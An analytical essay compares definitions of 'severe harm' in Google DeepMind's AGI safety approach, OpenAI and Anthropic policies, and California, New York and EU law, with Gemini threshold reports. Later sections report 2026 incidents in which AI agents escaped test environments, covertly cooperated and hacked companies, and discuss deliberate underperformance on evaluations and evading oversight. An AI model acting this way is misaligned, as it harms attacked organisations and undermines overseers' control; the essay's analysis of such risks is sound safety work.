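Some very large harms would not involve a distinct incident. Suppose 500 million people ask a chatbot for medical advice, and small errors in its answers raise each person's risk of dying in a given year by 1 in 10,000. The errors would cause 50,000 extra deaths a year. No single day would stand out, and each death would look like one of the many that bad advice already causes.

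Such deaths would also be hard to notice. If about 8 in 1,000 of these users would have died that year anyway, deaths among them would rise from 4 million to 4.05 million, or just over 1%. Doctors might attribute the increase to an ageing population or a bad winter. The regularity rule assumes that people can learn from frequent harms, but they can do so only if they notice the harm and trace its cause. Bengio and colleagues report that individual cases of AI-generated scams, fraud and blackmail are well documented, but systematic data on their frequency and severity remains limited.

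The chatbot might not qualify as an extreme risk under the 2023 definition either, because its harm is small relative to the number of users. But that definition can cover other slow harms. Shevlane and colleagues list disruptions such as a decline in public discourse and a gradual loss of human control over institutions. An AI company that looked only for incidents could miss these because they don't happen on a particular date.

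### Does "severe" mean "civilizational"?

Shah and colleagues define severe harms as incidents "consequential enough" to "significantly harm humanity". "Harm on a civilizational scale" is a natural paraphrase, although their definition mentions neither civilization nor a global scale. Writers on global catastrophic risk use very similar language. Baum and Barrett (2018), of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, describe global catastrophic risk as the risk of "significant harm to global human civilization". The wording in the U.S. Code is closer still to that of Shah and colleagues. It also covers incidents "consequential enough" to do significant harm, but specifies harm to civilization worldwide.

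Humanity and civilization can be harmed separately. A disease that killed 20 million people in a few months would do immense harm to humanity, but most governments, farms and universities would probably keep working. A worldwide dictatorship could set civilization back for generations while killing far fewer people.

Shah and colleagues call severe harm "a very high bar", which favours a demanding interpretation. In explaining why they leave out mistakes, they write that ordinary safety engineering has made severe harm from human error extremely unlikely, partly because the bar is so high. Human error has caused industrial accidents that killed thousands of people, so they presumably place the bar above most of those accidents.

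The threshold for severe harm could still be far below damage to civilization as a whole. The 2023 scale starts at tens of thousands of deaths. An attack that killed 50,000 people, about one in every 160,000 worldwide, could devastate a city and shock the world without setting back civilization. "Civilizational" therefore fairly describes the worst severe harms but is probably too strict for the whole category. A company that took the word literally might exclude such an attack from its safety plan.

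## What follows from giving severe harm no number?

Shah and colleagues deliberately left the threshold for severe harm open. They leave it to society, "guided by its collective risk tolerance and conceptualisation of harm", to judge the severity of harms between those that happen regularly and the permanent destruction of humanity. They write that this "isn't a matter for Google DeepMind to decide".

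Society would have to decide how much damage makes an outcome severe, such as whether the threshold is 50 deaths or 50,000. It would also have to decide how large a chance of such an outcome to accept in return for the benefits of AI. People who agree that 1,000 deaths would be severe may still disagree about whether to accept a one-in-1,000 chance of them each year.

### How could society decide?

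A parliament could write a figure into law, or a regulator could set one after consulting the public. Courts could also decide case by case what counts as severe harm, but they usually rule after the damage is done, which is too late when the harm is severe.

The paper's introduction doesn't choose between these procedures. It leaves governance questions that need "wider societal engagement" out of scope and expresses the hope that the paper will help build agreement on standards. Two months earlier, in the blog post on version 2.0 of the Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind (2025) wrote that choosing the right capability thresholds would require input from broader society, including governments, but that sentence doesn't specify a procedure.

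It is also unclear which society should set the threshold. An engineered virus released in one country would soon reach others, so most of the people at risk would have had no vote on a threshold set by a single country or state. California, for example, has passed the best-known American law on the subject but has only about 0.5% of the world's population.

### Definitions that give a number

OpenAI sets a high bar. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy for dangerous abilities, reserves the term "severe harm" for outcomes that kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. Before OpenAI tracks an ability closely, the risk also has to meet four other conditions:

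- There is a plausible path from the ability to the harm.
- Researchers can measure the ability.
- Nobody could have caused the same outcome, at that scale and cost, with the tools available in about 2021.
- The harm is immediate, or there is no feasible way to remedy it.

OpenAI's 2021 baseline serves much the same purpose as Google DeepMind's rule that regular harms are not severe, but works better. Under a literal reading of Google DeepMind's rule, AI-assisted attacks would no longer count as severe once they became common, whereas OpenAI would still compare them with what attackers could do in 2021.

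OpenAI has to put safeguards in place before releasing a model that reaches a "High" threshold in a tracked area. If a model reaches a "Critical" threshold, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, and has to halt development until it has specified adequate ones. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting this policy, but OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September, still relied on the policy's thresholds.

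The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, used a similar scale, giving thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of a catastrophe. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, that version matched capability levels with required protections, and Anthropic committed to pause if it could not put those protections in place in time. Anthropic substantially changed the policy in February 2026. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July, provides for risk reports and their review by outside experts.

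Two American states start much lower. California's SB 53, also called the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, and New York's RAISE Act both regulate "catastrophic risk". Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) gives the definition they share: a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage. The incident also has to involve a model that does one of three things:

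- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- commits certain crimes without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

Both laws use the definition mainly to require disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and summaries of their risk assessments. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes these requirements as identical in the two states. Developers must also report serious incidents. California allows 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger, according to JD Supra. In New York, developers must report a catastrophic risk that comes true, among other events, as IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* explains. A new state office there can add its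 own rules. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The European Union's AI Act defines systemic risk without a casualty figure. The risk must be specific to the most capable general-purpose models and have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread at scale. The Act's main numerical threshold applies to the model instead of the harm. It presumes that a model is among the most capable if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer then has to test the model, reduce the systemic risks and report serious incidents, which include any that cause a single death.

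| Definition | People harmed | Financial damage | Must it be one incident? | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe harm in Google DeepMind's 2025 approach | No figure | No figure | Yes | The plan covers the risk if it comes from misuse or misalignment |
| Severe harm in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | No | Safeguards before release or during development |
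| Catastrophic risk in California's SB 53 | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | Yes | Published risk framework, risk assessments and incident reports |
| Catastrophic risk in New York's amended RAISE Act | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | Yes | The same kinds of disclosure, from January 2027 |
| Systemic risk in the EU's AI Act | No figure | No figure | No | Tests, risk reduction and incident reports |

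Because these definitions give a figure for both casualties and damage, they imply a dollar amount per person. Under the state laws, $1 billion of damage counts as much as 50 casualties, which is $20 million per person. If "thousands" starts at 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" at $200 billion, the amount in OpenAI's policy is $100 million per person. OpenAI and the states may not have intended to set these amounts.

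New York's figure also changed during the legislative process. The *Guide to the RAISE Act* describes an earlier text with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor then negotiated amendments with lawmakers and signed them on 27 March 2026. The amendments lowered the threshold to more than 50. A society can decide how much harm is too much in this way. Nobody derived the final number from a theory of severity, but voters know who chose it and can ask for a different one.

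### One attack under each definition

Suppose a criminal uses an AI model to break into the computers of a region's hospitals and power companies. Sixty people die, and the damage comes to $2 billion.

The attack is far below OpenAI's bar for severe harm. The casualties are too few, unless it also gravely injured thousands of people, and the damage is about 1% of $200 billion. But OpenAI's thresholds describe what a model can do, such as automate an entire cyberattack on a reasonably well-defended target. A model with that ability would need safeguards however many people died in one particular attack.

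The attack exceeds both figures in the two state laws, but it qualifies only if it also fits one of the three routes. If the model carried out most of the attack by itself, it may have committed a listed crime without meaningful human oversight. If the criminal directed each step and used the model only to write code, the attack probably doesn't qualify.

OpenAI uses "severe harm" for different scales of harm in two documents. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet California's and the EU's rules, includes among its risks of "severe harm" a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage or losses. It covers cyberattacks by people as well as by models acting alone. The Preparedness Framework uses the same term for thousands of casualties. OpenAI explains that the Preparedness Framework reflects its own practices and may define catastrophic risk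 differently from the law.

In the EU, the attack would be a serious incident if the model had led to the deaths. Whether the underlying risk was systemic would depend on how far such attacks could spread, which can't be determined from the death toll alone.

Google DeepMind's definition does not settle whether a hospital attack that kills 60 people counts as severe harm. Criminals attack hospitals regularly, but those attacks do not regularly kill that many people. Such an attack also comes nowhere near destroying humanity, so it falls in the range where Shah and colleagues leave the decision to society.

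California and New York lawmakers used a threshold of 50 deaths to choose which risks companies must disclose, but Shah and colleagues want to identify harms so bad that no one can wait for the first case and learn from it. An airline crash that kills 60 passengers exceeds the states' threshold, yet airlines became much safer by studying crashes of about that size. A threshold of 50 deaths is therefore probably too low for the 2025 approach.

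### "Severe harm" in the Frontier Safety Framework

Google uses "severe harm" to set the thresholds at which a model needs extra protection, so the missing number affects decisions about real products. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025), in force when the 2025 approach came out, described these thresholds as the levels at which a model may pose a "heightened risk of severe harm". Google kept that wording in versions 3.0 (September 2025) and 3.1 (April 2026).

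Each revision made other parts of the framework more precise. In version 3.0, Google DeepMind (2025) "sharpened" the definitions of its capability thresholds and added explicit decisions about whether a risk was acceptable. Version 3.1 introduced a lower set of thresholds, called Tracked Capability Levels, for harm that is "significant" but not severe, and added a glossary that defines neither "significant" nor "severe". It gives no figure for severe harm, although Google published it after California and New York had both passed laws with numerical thresholds for harm, and its first footnote links to Anthropic's plan for complying with SB 53.

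Google's Framework also uses "significant" in a way that conflicts with the 2025 approach. Shah and colleagues define severe harm as incidents that "significantly harm humanity", but in the Framework a significant harm can be less than severe. The two uses are compatible if significantly harming humanity is much worse than causing significant harm, but neither document explains how much worse.

The lower tier makes the line between "severe" and "significant" more important. When a model could help someone carry out a chemical attack, Google has to write a safety case if it expects the harm to be severe. If it expects the harm to be only significant, it still assesses the remaining risk but doesn't need a safety case. Cyberattacks have no lower tier. If Google judged attacks that killed 60 people to be less than severe, a model that helped with them would not reach any cyber threshold, and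 only the company's ordinary safety practices would apply.

The Framework also leaves open whether "severe" describes the harm an attack would cause or the expected harm a model adds. Its threshold for weapons refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale", and expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. If a model raises the yearly chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people by one percentage point, the additional expected harm is 100 deaths a year. The model might reach the threshold because an attack that kills 10,000 people is severe, or fall short of it because 100 expected deaths a year are too few. A number for severe harm would settle this only if Google also specified which quantity it applied to.

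### The judgement inside a capability threshold

Google can't set a capability threshold without making its own judgement of severity. The Framework describes the procedure, which has roughly five steps:

1. Google's researchers identify ways in which a model could cause harm.
2. They decide which of the outcomes would be severe.
3. They work out the minimum abilities a model would need to cause those outcomes.
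4. They choose tests for these abilities, and an earlier warning level so that they have time to prepare.
5. When a model reaches a threshold, an internal body decides whether the risk that remains after protections is acceptable.

The second step is the decision Shah and colleagues assign to society, and the fifth sets a risk tolerance. Google acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". The Framework measures help with weapons in "reference scenarios" that it doesn't describe. These scenarios may well include death tolls, in which case Google already works with numbers that the public can't see.

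The fifth step also depends on what competitors do. Google may consider the abilities and safeguards of models that are already available, because releasing another may add little danger if a similar model with weak safeguards is already on sale. That is sensible for a single release, but the risk could grow over a series of them. Five companies could each correctly conclude that their own model adds little danger, and the total could still exceed what the public would have accepted.

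Other developers face the same problem. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation group METR, compares twelve companies' policies, including Google's. It finds that they set thresholds at which specific abilities would pose severe risk, so someone at each company has to decide what "severe" means. OpenAI's figures leave less to judgment, but its staff still have to estimate how many people a model could help to kill, and its leadership can reject its safety advisers' recommendations.

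### Should a company state a figure?

An exact number can make harm seem more predictable than it is. The state laws draw the line between 50 and 51 deaths from a single incident, but no developer can predict the toll of a future attack that closely. "A single incident" also needs interpretation. If criminals use a model to attack 40 hospitals over a month and two people die at each, the 80 deaths pass the threshold if the attacks count as one incident, but not if each attack counts separately.

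A published figure might also suggest that any harm below it is tolerable. OpenAI guards against this reading by explaining that it also protects against many lesser harms, and that it set a high bar so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size. Google DeepMind avoids the problem by giving no number, which also means that a company with a commercial interest in releasing models doesn't choose how many deaths count as severe.

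The decision does not stay open, though, which weakens that last argument. Google releases new models whether or not society has reached a view, and each time its staff have to apply some standard. Shah and colleagues leave the threshold to society but give no procedure for setting it, so the company sets it by default. Informing governments also depends on Google's own assessment. Under the Framework, the company "aims" to share information with them if it judges that a model at one of its main thresholds poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety.

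An open definition is also hard to enforce. Suppose tests suggest that a model could help someone kill 3,000 people. If OpenAI treated this as less than severe, critics could point to its own policy, whereas with Google they could say only that they disagreed. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside assessment, considers the new version an improvement overall, especially because of the lower tier and stronger security standard. But it finds the new governance section thin and criticises the reliance on internal judgement with limited external accountability. That section is a single paragraph that mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews but doesn't name the body that accepts a risk.

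In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung propose a way to combine numbers with judgement. A risk threshold would limit how much an AI system may raise the probability of a given amount of damage. The researchers consider this more principled than a capability threshold but much harder to assess reliably. They therefore recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and base most decisions on the capability thresholds. They think regulators should eventually define how much risk is acceptable.

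Their proposal suggests that a company can state its own threshold without imposing it on the public. OpenAI has published its own figure and still works with the much lower one that California's lawmakers chose. Google DeepMind could likewise publish a provisional figure and replace it when a legislature or regulator sets another.

A company's figure might still influence the public decision. GovAI reports that company safety frameworks served as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU, so lawmakers could copy a number from them. But California and New York did not do this for casualties. Their threshold is about one-fortieth of OpenAI's, if OpenAI's "thousands" means at least 2,000.

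Google could also make its standard easier to check without choosing a single number. It could publish its reference scenarios with a rough range of deaths and damage for each, and omit the technical details that might help an attacker. It could say which scenarios it considers severe, which it considers only significant, and how likely it thinks each is. Outsiders could compare those judgements with the law and with other companies' policies, and lawmakers would have specific cases to accept or reject.

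## Can AI cause severe harm before it reaches Exceptional AGI?

AI can probably cause severe harm before it reaches Exceptional AGI (Level 4), because severe harm depends on particular abilities, while Exceptional AGI requires high ability at most mental work. A system far below Level 4 might have the one skill that an attacker lacks. Shah and colleagues accept this when they decline to name a single level at which the dangers begin. But their chapter on timelines cites *Levels of AGI* for the view that many of the most serious concerns are likely to emerge at Level 4.

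### Does *Levels of AGI* support that view?

Morris and colleagues associate existential and other very extreme risks with two levels, Exceptional AGI and artificial superintelligence. Their example is a system that outperforms its human operators at a broad range of tasks and deceives them to reach a badly specified goal. They make the claim in one sentence, without an experiment or model to support it, and call for a fuller analysis of the risks at each level.

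Severe harm is a wider category than existential risk, so even if Morris and colleagues are right about where existential risk begins, other severe harms could occur sooner.

Google DeepMind expects different risks below Exceptional AGI. At Levels 1 and 2, and for narrow systems at every level, it thinks the risks come more from what people do with the AI, whether by accident or on purpose. At Level 3 it expects economic disruption, as AI becomes good enough to replace workers in more industries, but less danger from AI doing its tasks incorrectly. It also worries that progress from one level to the next could outpace diplomacy and regulation, destabilising relations between countries.

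This claim is about where the risk comes from, and risk from people can still be very large. Using a Level 1 system to bring down a country's power grid would be misuse, which is one of the two routes to severe harm that the 2025 approach covers. Morris and colleagues' group of narrow systems includes superhuman ones, so it would include a program that found software flaws better than any person.

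They also warn that the order in which a system acquires skills may matter for safety. For example, strong knowledge of chemical engineering could be dangerous in a system that has not yet learned to reason well about ethics.

### One strong skill

Suppose a model is at the 99th percentile of skilled adults at finding software flaws and at the 40th percentile in most other mental work. It would be at Level 1 of the levels scheme, with the chatbots of 2023 and three levels below Exceptional AGI, because it is worse than the median skilled adult at most tasks.

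In misuse, people can do whatever the model can't, so the model only has to provide the ability that is scarce among those who want to cause harm. For example, a criminal group that wants to break into hospital computers may already know how to choose a target and collect a ransom, and lack only a supply of unpatched software flaws. A model that can find such flaws would help the group even if it were bad at drafting contracts.

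For example, suppose 200 groups want to carry out a national-scale cyberattack but only 2 have the skill. If each skilled group has a 1% chance of succeeding in a given year, the chance of at least one success is about 2%. If a model gives 18 more groups the same skill, the chance rises to about 18%, even though the model has done nothing the first two groups couldn't already do. A percentile doesn't capture this change because it compares the model with people, while the added danger depends on what people can do with the model that they couldn't do without it.

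The model might not even need to reach the 99th percentile. An attacker can run it many times at little cost, and can often confirm a suspected flaw by testing it, so the model can be useful even with a failure rate that few employers would accept from a human specialist. If a weaker model finds a usable flaw in only 1 of every 100 attempts, and the attempts are independent, 500 attempts will find at least one more than 99% of the time.

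Other dangerous projects are harder to complete with one strong skill. A biological weapon, for instance, also requires materials and laboratory work. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, observes that cyber threats are becoming real faster than threats in other fields, partly because everything in the cyber environment is already digital. It recommends that evaluators identify which bottleneck a model removes, how this changes the speed, scale or expertise involved, and which human tasks and physical obstacles remain. By that standard, models at the same skill percentile could pose very different amounts of danger in software and in biology.

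Breadth matters more for misalignment. A misaligned system has nobody to make up for its weaknesses unless it recruits help. To do severe harm, it would probably have to plan over a long period, avoid monitoring and obtain resources, and a system at the 40th percentile in most of these skills would probably be detected. This is a good reason to expect the danger from misalignment to grow with general ability, as Morris and colleagues' example suggests. The argument is weaker if nobody is monitoring the system closely, or if several systems can combine their skills.

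### How capability thresholds treat an uneven model

The Frontier Safety Framework starts with the harm a model could cause instead of its overall ability. Google assesses dangerous abilities separately from the model's other abilities, so a low score for drafting contracts doesn't offset a high score for breaking into computers.

The main thresholds in version 3.1 require different levels of general ability. The last column is an estimate and is not part of the Framework.

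| Threshold | What a model at this level does | Breadth needed |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Gives people with low to medium resources enough help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons to add severe expected harm | Low, because the user can supply other skills |
| Cyber | Gives enough help with high-impact cyberattacks to add severe expected harm | Low, for the same reason |
| Harmful manipulation (exploratory) | Substantially changes people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, adding severe expected harm | Low outside persuasion |
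| Acceleration of AI research | Has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | Moderate, because people can do part of the work |
| Automation of AI research | Can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at a similar cost | High within AI research |

The last threshold comes closest to Exceptional AGI. A research team has to choose good questions, write software, interpret results and learn new methods, and Google's teams presumably include some of the best people in the field. But a system could do all of this and still be poor at unrelated mental work.

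The made-up model's percentile alone doesn't determine whether it reaches the cyber threshold. An attack has several stages after someone finds a flaw, and a model at the 40th percentile in those stages would help skilled criminals more than amateurs. Google would have to estimate how much harm this help adds compared with a world without generative AI. It would also test the model with suitable tools and extra computing power, because attackers would use them.

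Google also sets a lower "alert threshold" for each main threshold. A model that reaches an alert threshold isn't necessarily dangerous, but it might reach the main threshold before Google's next full assessment, so the company examines it more closely.

Thresholds only work for dangers that someone has foreseen. The current ones cover weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and AI research, with a lower tier that includes signs of misalignment. A model that was exceptionally good at destabilising financial markets through trading might reach none of them. Google says it keeps looking for other kinds of severe risk, but it would have to recognise this one before setting a threshold for it.

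### What Google has reported about Gemini

In April 2025, Shah and colleagues thought existing models were not capable of causing severe harm. They thought cyberattacks were likely to become an exception soon, because AI had found at least one previously unknown flaw in real software.

Google DeepMind similarly concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro, its leading model in spring 2025, had not crossed the company's weapons threshold despite its technical knowledge. The threshold then referred to help that would substantially increase a poorly resourced person's ability to cause mass casualties. According to the AI Agent Index, a catalogue of AI systems hosted by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the model gave detailed technical information about biological, radiological and nuclear topics. But no Gemini model of the time consistently or completely helped users through the key bottleneck stages.

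Later models came closer in cybersecurity. The *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* on ConductAtlas, a website that tracks AI companies' published documents, records that Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the cyber alert threshold, as Gemini 3 Pro had, but not the main threshold. Both models illustrate how a model can approach a threshold for severe harm while its general ability is well short of Exceptional AGI.

The Framework's approach to misalignment was still exploratory when Google published its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) in November. Version 3.1 added a lower-tier level for a model that is aware enough of its situation, and good enough at avoiding basic oversight, that Google can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control. This level also depends on a few specific abilities rather than a percentile.

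In September 2026 Google initially withheld Gemini 4 Argon from the public, as Agence France-Presse reported in Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The company gave it first to a select group of people who defend computer systems. Google said the model had found a critical flaw in software used by hospitals around the world, according to Kovacs's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (2026). The ability to find such flaws can help criminals break in as well as help defenders get them fixed. Google's decision to delay general access shows that it took the model's abilities seriously. It doesn't prove that Argon reached the cyber threshold, since a company can be cautious before a model gets there.

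A month later, in *Gemini 4 Carbon*, Kavukcuoglu (2026) introduced a newer model as Google's strongest and described its cybersecurity abilities as state of the art.

The evidence on AI research is less clear. In its safety report on Argon, Google found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI was automating some parts of the work. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (Decrypt, October 2026) adds that about 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a person's guidance or contribution. If these findings are right, Argon had not reached the acceleration threshold, which requires progress to be substantially faster than in the past.

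But Koray Kavukcuoglu, who wrote the Gemini 4 Carbon announcement, gave a different account in November. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, November 2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains. The two accounts may be compatible, because AI could contribute a lot while research also gets harder, or the situation may have changed in the weeks between them. Outsiders can't easily tell, because Google judges this threshold partly from information about its own progress.

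A low test score could also make a model look further from a threshold than it is if the model deliberately underperformed. Google's assessment of Argon's ability to help with weapons includes a section on whether the model recognised that it was being tested and scored lower on purpose.

### The cyber incidents of 2026

AI models from several companies entered real outside systems in 2026. In *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks*, Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) describe how AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got onto the internet from supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into companies, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They report that OpenAI's agents had been communicating and collaborating before the Hugging Face attack, which suggests that AI systems can sometimes make up for one another's limits without a human accomplice.

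Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July and September. According to its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, but judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

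Meta and Google had similar cases. CNN reported Meta's in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026), and the Indian Express reported Google's in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026).

These incidents complicate Morris and colleagues' expectation that risks below Level 3 come more from human actions. In Anthropic's cases, people set the models a hacking task and made the configuration error that gave them the opportunity to attack real companies. But nobody wanted such an attack, and the models' own behaviour led to the break-in. Misalignment can therefore have effects outside the laboratory before a model outperforms nearly all specialists.

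People also carried out more attacks using AI. On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September, according to *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (CyberScoop, November 2026). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to other models. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not a new kind of attack, and that good security practice would prevent nearly all of those it had seen.

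### Did any of this amount to severe harm?

None of the incidents comes close to severe harm as Shah and colleagues define it. Break-ins at individual companies happen regularly, and nothing reported about the ones during tests suggests significant harm to humanity. The test incidents were unusual because an AI system carried them out without anyone intending it. That is a good reason to investigate them, but it doesn't make the harm they caused any larger.

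The rise in ordinary attacks doesn't qualify either, though it could become very costly without any new skill. Suppose there were 10,000 successful attacks a year, each causing $1 million in damage, for a total of $10 billion. If AI made attacks cheap enough to multiply their number by 20, the total would be $200 billion, around the level OpenAI calls severe. Under the 2025 approach, this might still not count, because the damage would come from 200,000 separate attacks rather than one incident.

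The absence of severe harm so far is only weak evidence that the models couldn't cause it. Entering one company's network is much easier than disabling a whole country's hospitals, so the 2026 incidents don't show that the models could disable them. They also don't show what would happen if a determined group used such a model to attack essential services for months. The capability tests are meant to determine this, and the results for Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro suggest that cyberattacks are a more urgent concern than a system's overall level.

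### What is the level good for, then?

Level 4 is a poor signal for when to start protecting against misuse. A company that waited for Exceptional AGI before preparing for AI-assisted cyberattacks would have ignored the alert thresholds that Gemini models have already reached. A law that applied only from Level 4 would also come too late, and would be hard to enforce without an agreed test for that level.

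The Exceptional AGI level is more useful for designing protections that must keep working as AI becomes more capable. For example, oversight that relies on a person noticing subtle errors may work for today's models but fail for an Exceptional AGI.

Breadth also makes misuse more dangerous, though misuse doesn't require it. If an attack needs five skills that occur independently, each in one of every ten hostile groups, then one group in 100,000 has all five. A model that supplies one of the skills raises this to one in 10,000. A model that supplies all five leaves every group with only whatever physical work the attack requires. An Exceptional AGI could come close to supplying all the skills needed for many kinds of attack, including some for which nobody has set a threshold.

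For this reason, a record of a model's level in each skill would be more informative than one overall level. Morris and colleagues recommend that developers publish such a record with their models. They also lean towards including dangerous abilities, such as deception and advanced biochemistry, in a future test for AGI, which would connect their scale to particular risks. They acknowledge that malicious developers could use a public test to train models to be better at those abilities.

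## Which harms does the plan leave out?

Google DeepMind's plan covers severe harm only if it comes from misuse or misalignment. Suppose an engineered virus kills ten million people. The plan covers this if a terrorist used an AI system to design the virus, or if a misaligned system knowingly released it. The plan leaves it out if an AI system doing vaccine research made the virus without recognising the danger, which would be a mistake. It also leaves it out if competition had led every laboratory in the field to cut back on safety checks, which would be a structural risk.

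### Why does the plan leave out mistakes?

Safety engineering practices such as testing already make severe accidents from human mistakes rare, and Shah and colleagues expect these practices to work about as well on AI mistakes.

Mistakes are also easier to stop than attacks. Companies and governments that face attackers already need defences that can withstand someone looking for gaps. A bank that stops a skilled thief from emptying its accounts will usually also stop an AI agent that enters the wrong number. Zvi largely agrees. He thinks that without an intelligent adversary, people can use their own intelligence and the AI's to fix a mistake like any other problem. But he expects mistakes to keep growing in importance for a long time and thinks someone needs a plan for them.

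Shah and colleagues briefly recommend four protections:

- *More capable AI*: mistakes come from a lack of ability or information, so better systems should make fewer of them.
- *No AI where the stakes are extreme*: few settings exist in which a handful of actions could cause severe harm, and governments could ban AI from those. In 2024 the leaders of the United States and China affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.
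- *Shields*: a separate system checks that each action is safe before it takes effect. Engineers used this method to keep an AI system that cools data centres within safe limits.
- *Staged deployment*: developers test a system in increasingly risky settings and fix faults along the way, as they do with self-driving cars.

The comparison with human error has a weakness, because copies of one AI system share the same faults. A pharmacist who misreads a dosage table endangers the customers of one pharmacy, while an AI system with the same fault could endanger customers at 5,000 pharmacies on the same day. Staged deployment helps if the fault shows up at the first few pharmacies, but not if it appears only in rare conditions, such as a shortage of the usual drug.

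### What does an AI "know"?

The plan covers misalignment but leaves out mistakes. Shah and colleagues distinguish the two by why the AI caused harm. In misalignment, the harm comes from *intrinsic* factors, which the system could in principle predict and which must therefore be present in the system or its training. In a mistake, the reasons are *extrinsic*, meaning that they lie in the system's surroundings.

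The paper's example of an extrinsic reason is a joke about death that would normally be funny, but the user is at a funeral. The joke is a mistake because the AI had no way to know this. If the user had mentioned the funeral, the same joke could be misalignment.

In another, much more dangerous example, an AI system designs a new compound at someone's request, and the compound turns out to be unexpectedly destructive. Shah and colleagues compare it with ice-nine, a substance in Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle* that freezes any water it touches. The harm comes from the compound's chemistry and not from anything in the AI system, so this is also a mistake.

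An AI can "know" something in this sense without being able to state it. Researchers can train a small program, called a probe, to detect from a model's internal activity whether the model represents a particular fact. If a probe could detect the factor behind a harmful output, that factor counts as intrinsic. A lending system that rejects more applicants from a minority group because part of the model responds to their group is therefore misaligned, even though nobody would say it set out to discriminate.

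This broad meaning of "know" separates harms that an overseer could find by inspecting the AI system from harms that they couldn't. An overseer with access to everything in the lending system could find the bias and correct it. The same access to the system that designed the compound wouldn't reveal the danger, because the system doesn't represent it, so someone would have to test the compound itself.

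The line between mistakes and misalignment is harder to draw in real cases. Shah and colleagues give the example of an AI that took sarcasm seriously and suggested adding glue to pizza to make the cheese stick, which they class as a mistake. The same advice could count as misalignment if a probe showed that the model had detected the sarcasm, so nobody could classify the case from the advice alone.

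Zvi objects to the definition of misalignment. He thinks it shouldn't depend on whether an output causes harm, or so heavily on intrinsic reasons, and would pay more attention to whether the results differ from what people intended. His approach suits a customer deciding whether to trust a system, since the customer cares about the results whatever their cause. A developer also needs to know the cause to decide what to repair.

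Whether a harm counts as a mistake or as misalignment also depends on how capable the AI is. A system that knows more chemistry can predict more of what a compound will do. If it foresees the danger and makes the compound anyway, the harm results from misalignment, which the plan covers. Because it can predict more, an Exceptional AGI should make fewer mistakes on familiar problems, but it might also do more research on questions where nobody can predict the outcome.

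### New technologies and mirror life

Shah and colleagues think a mistake could most plausibly cause severe harm in two settings. One is scientific research, where an AI system might develop a dangerous technology without realising what the technology could do. Their example is mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in natural life. In December 2024 a group of scientists warned that mirror bacteria might evade the immune defences of people, animals and plants. Shah and colleagues write that, without that warning, an AI might have developed mirror life and not understood the risks.

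The four protections are weaker in research than in industry. Governments can ban AI from decisions about nuclear weapons because the danger is well known, but a research project may look harmless until it leads to a dangerous discovery. A shield can check only for dangers its designers anticipated, and staged deployment fails if the first release causes a disaster.

More capable AI would recognise more dangers in advance, but it would also do more research. Suppose laboratories run 10,000 projects a year and one of them produces something very dangerous by accident. If AI raised the number of projects to a million and cut the accident rate to one in 100,000, there would be ten such accidents a year.

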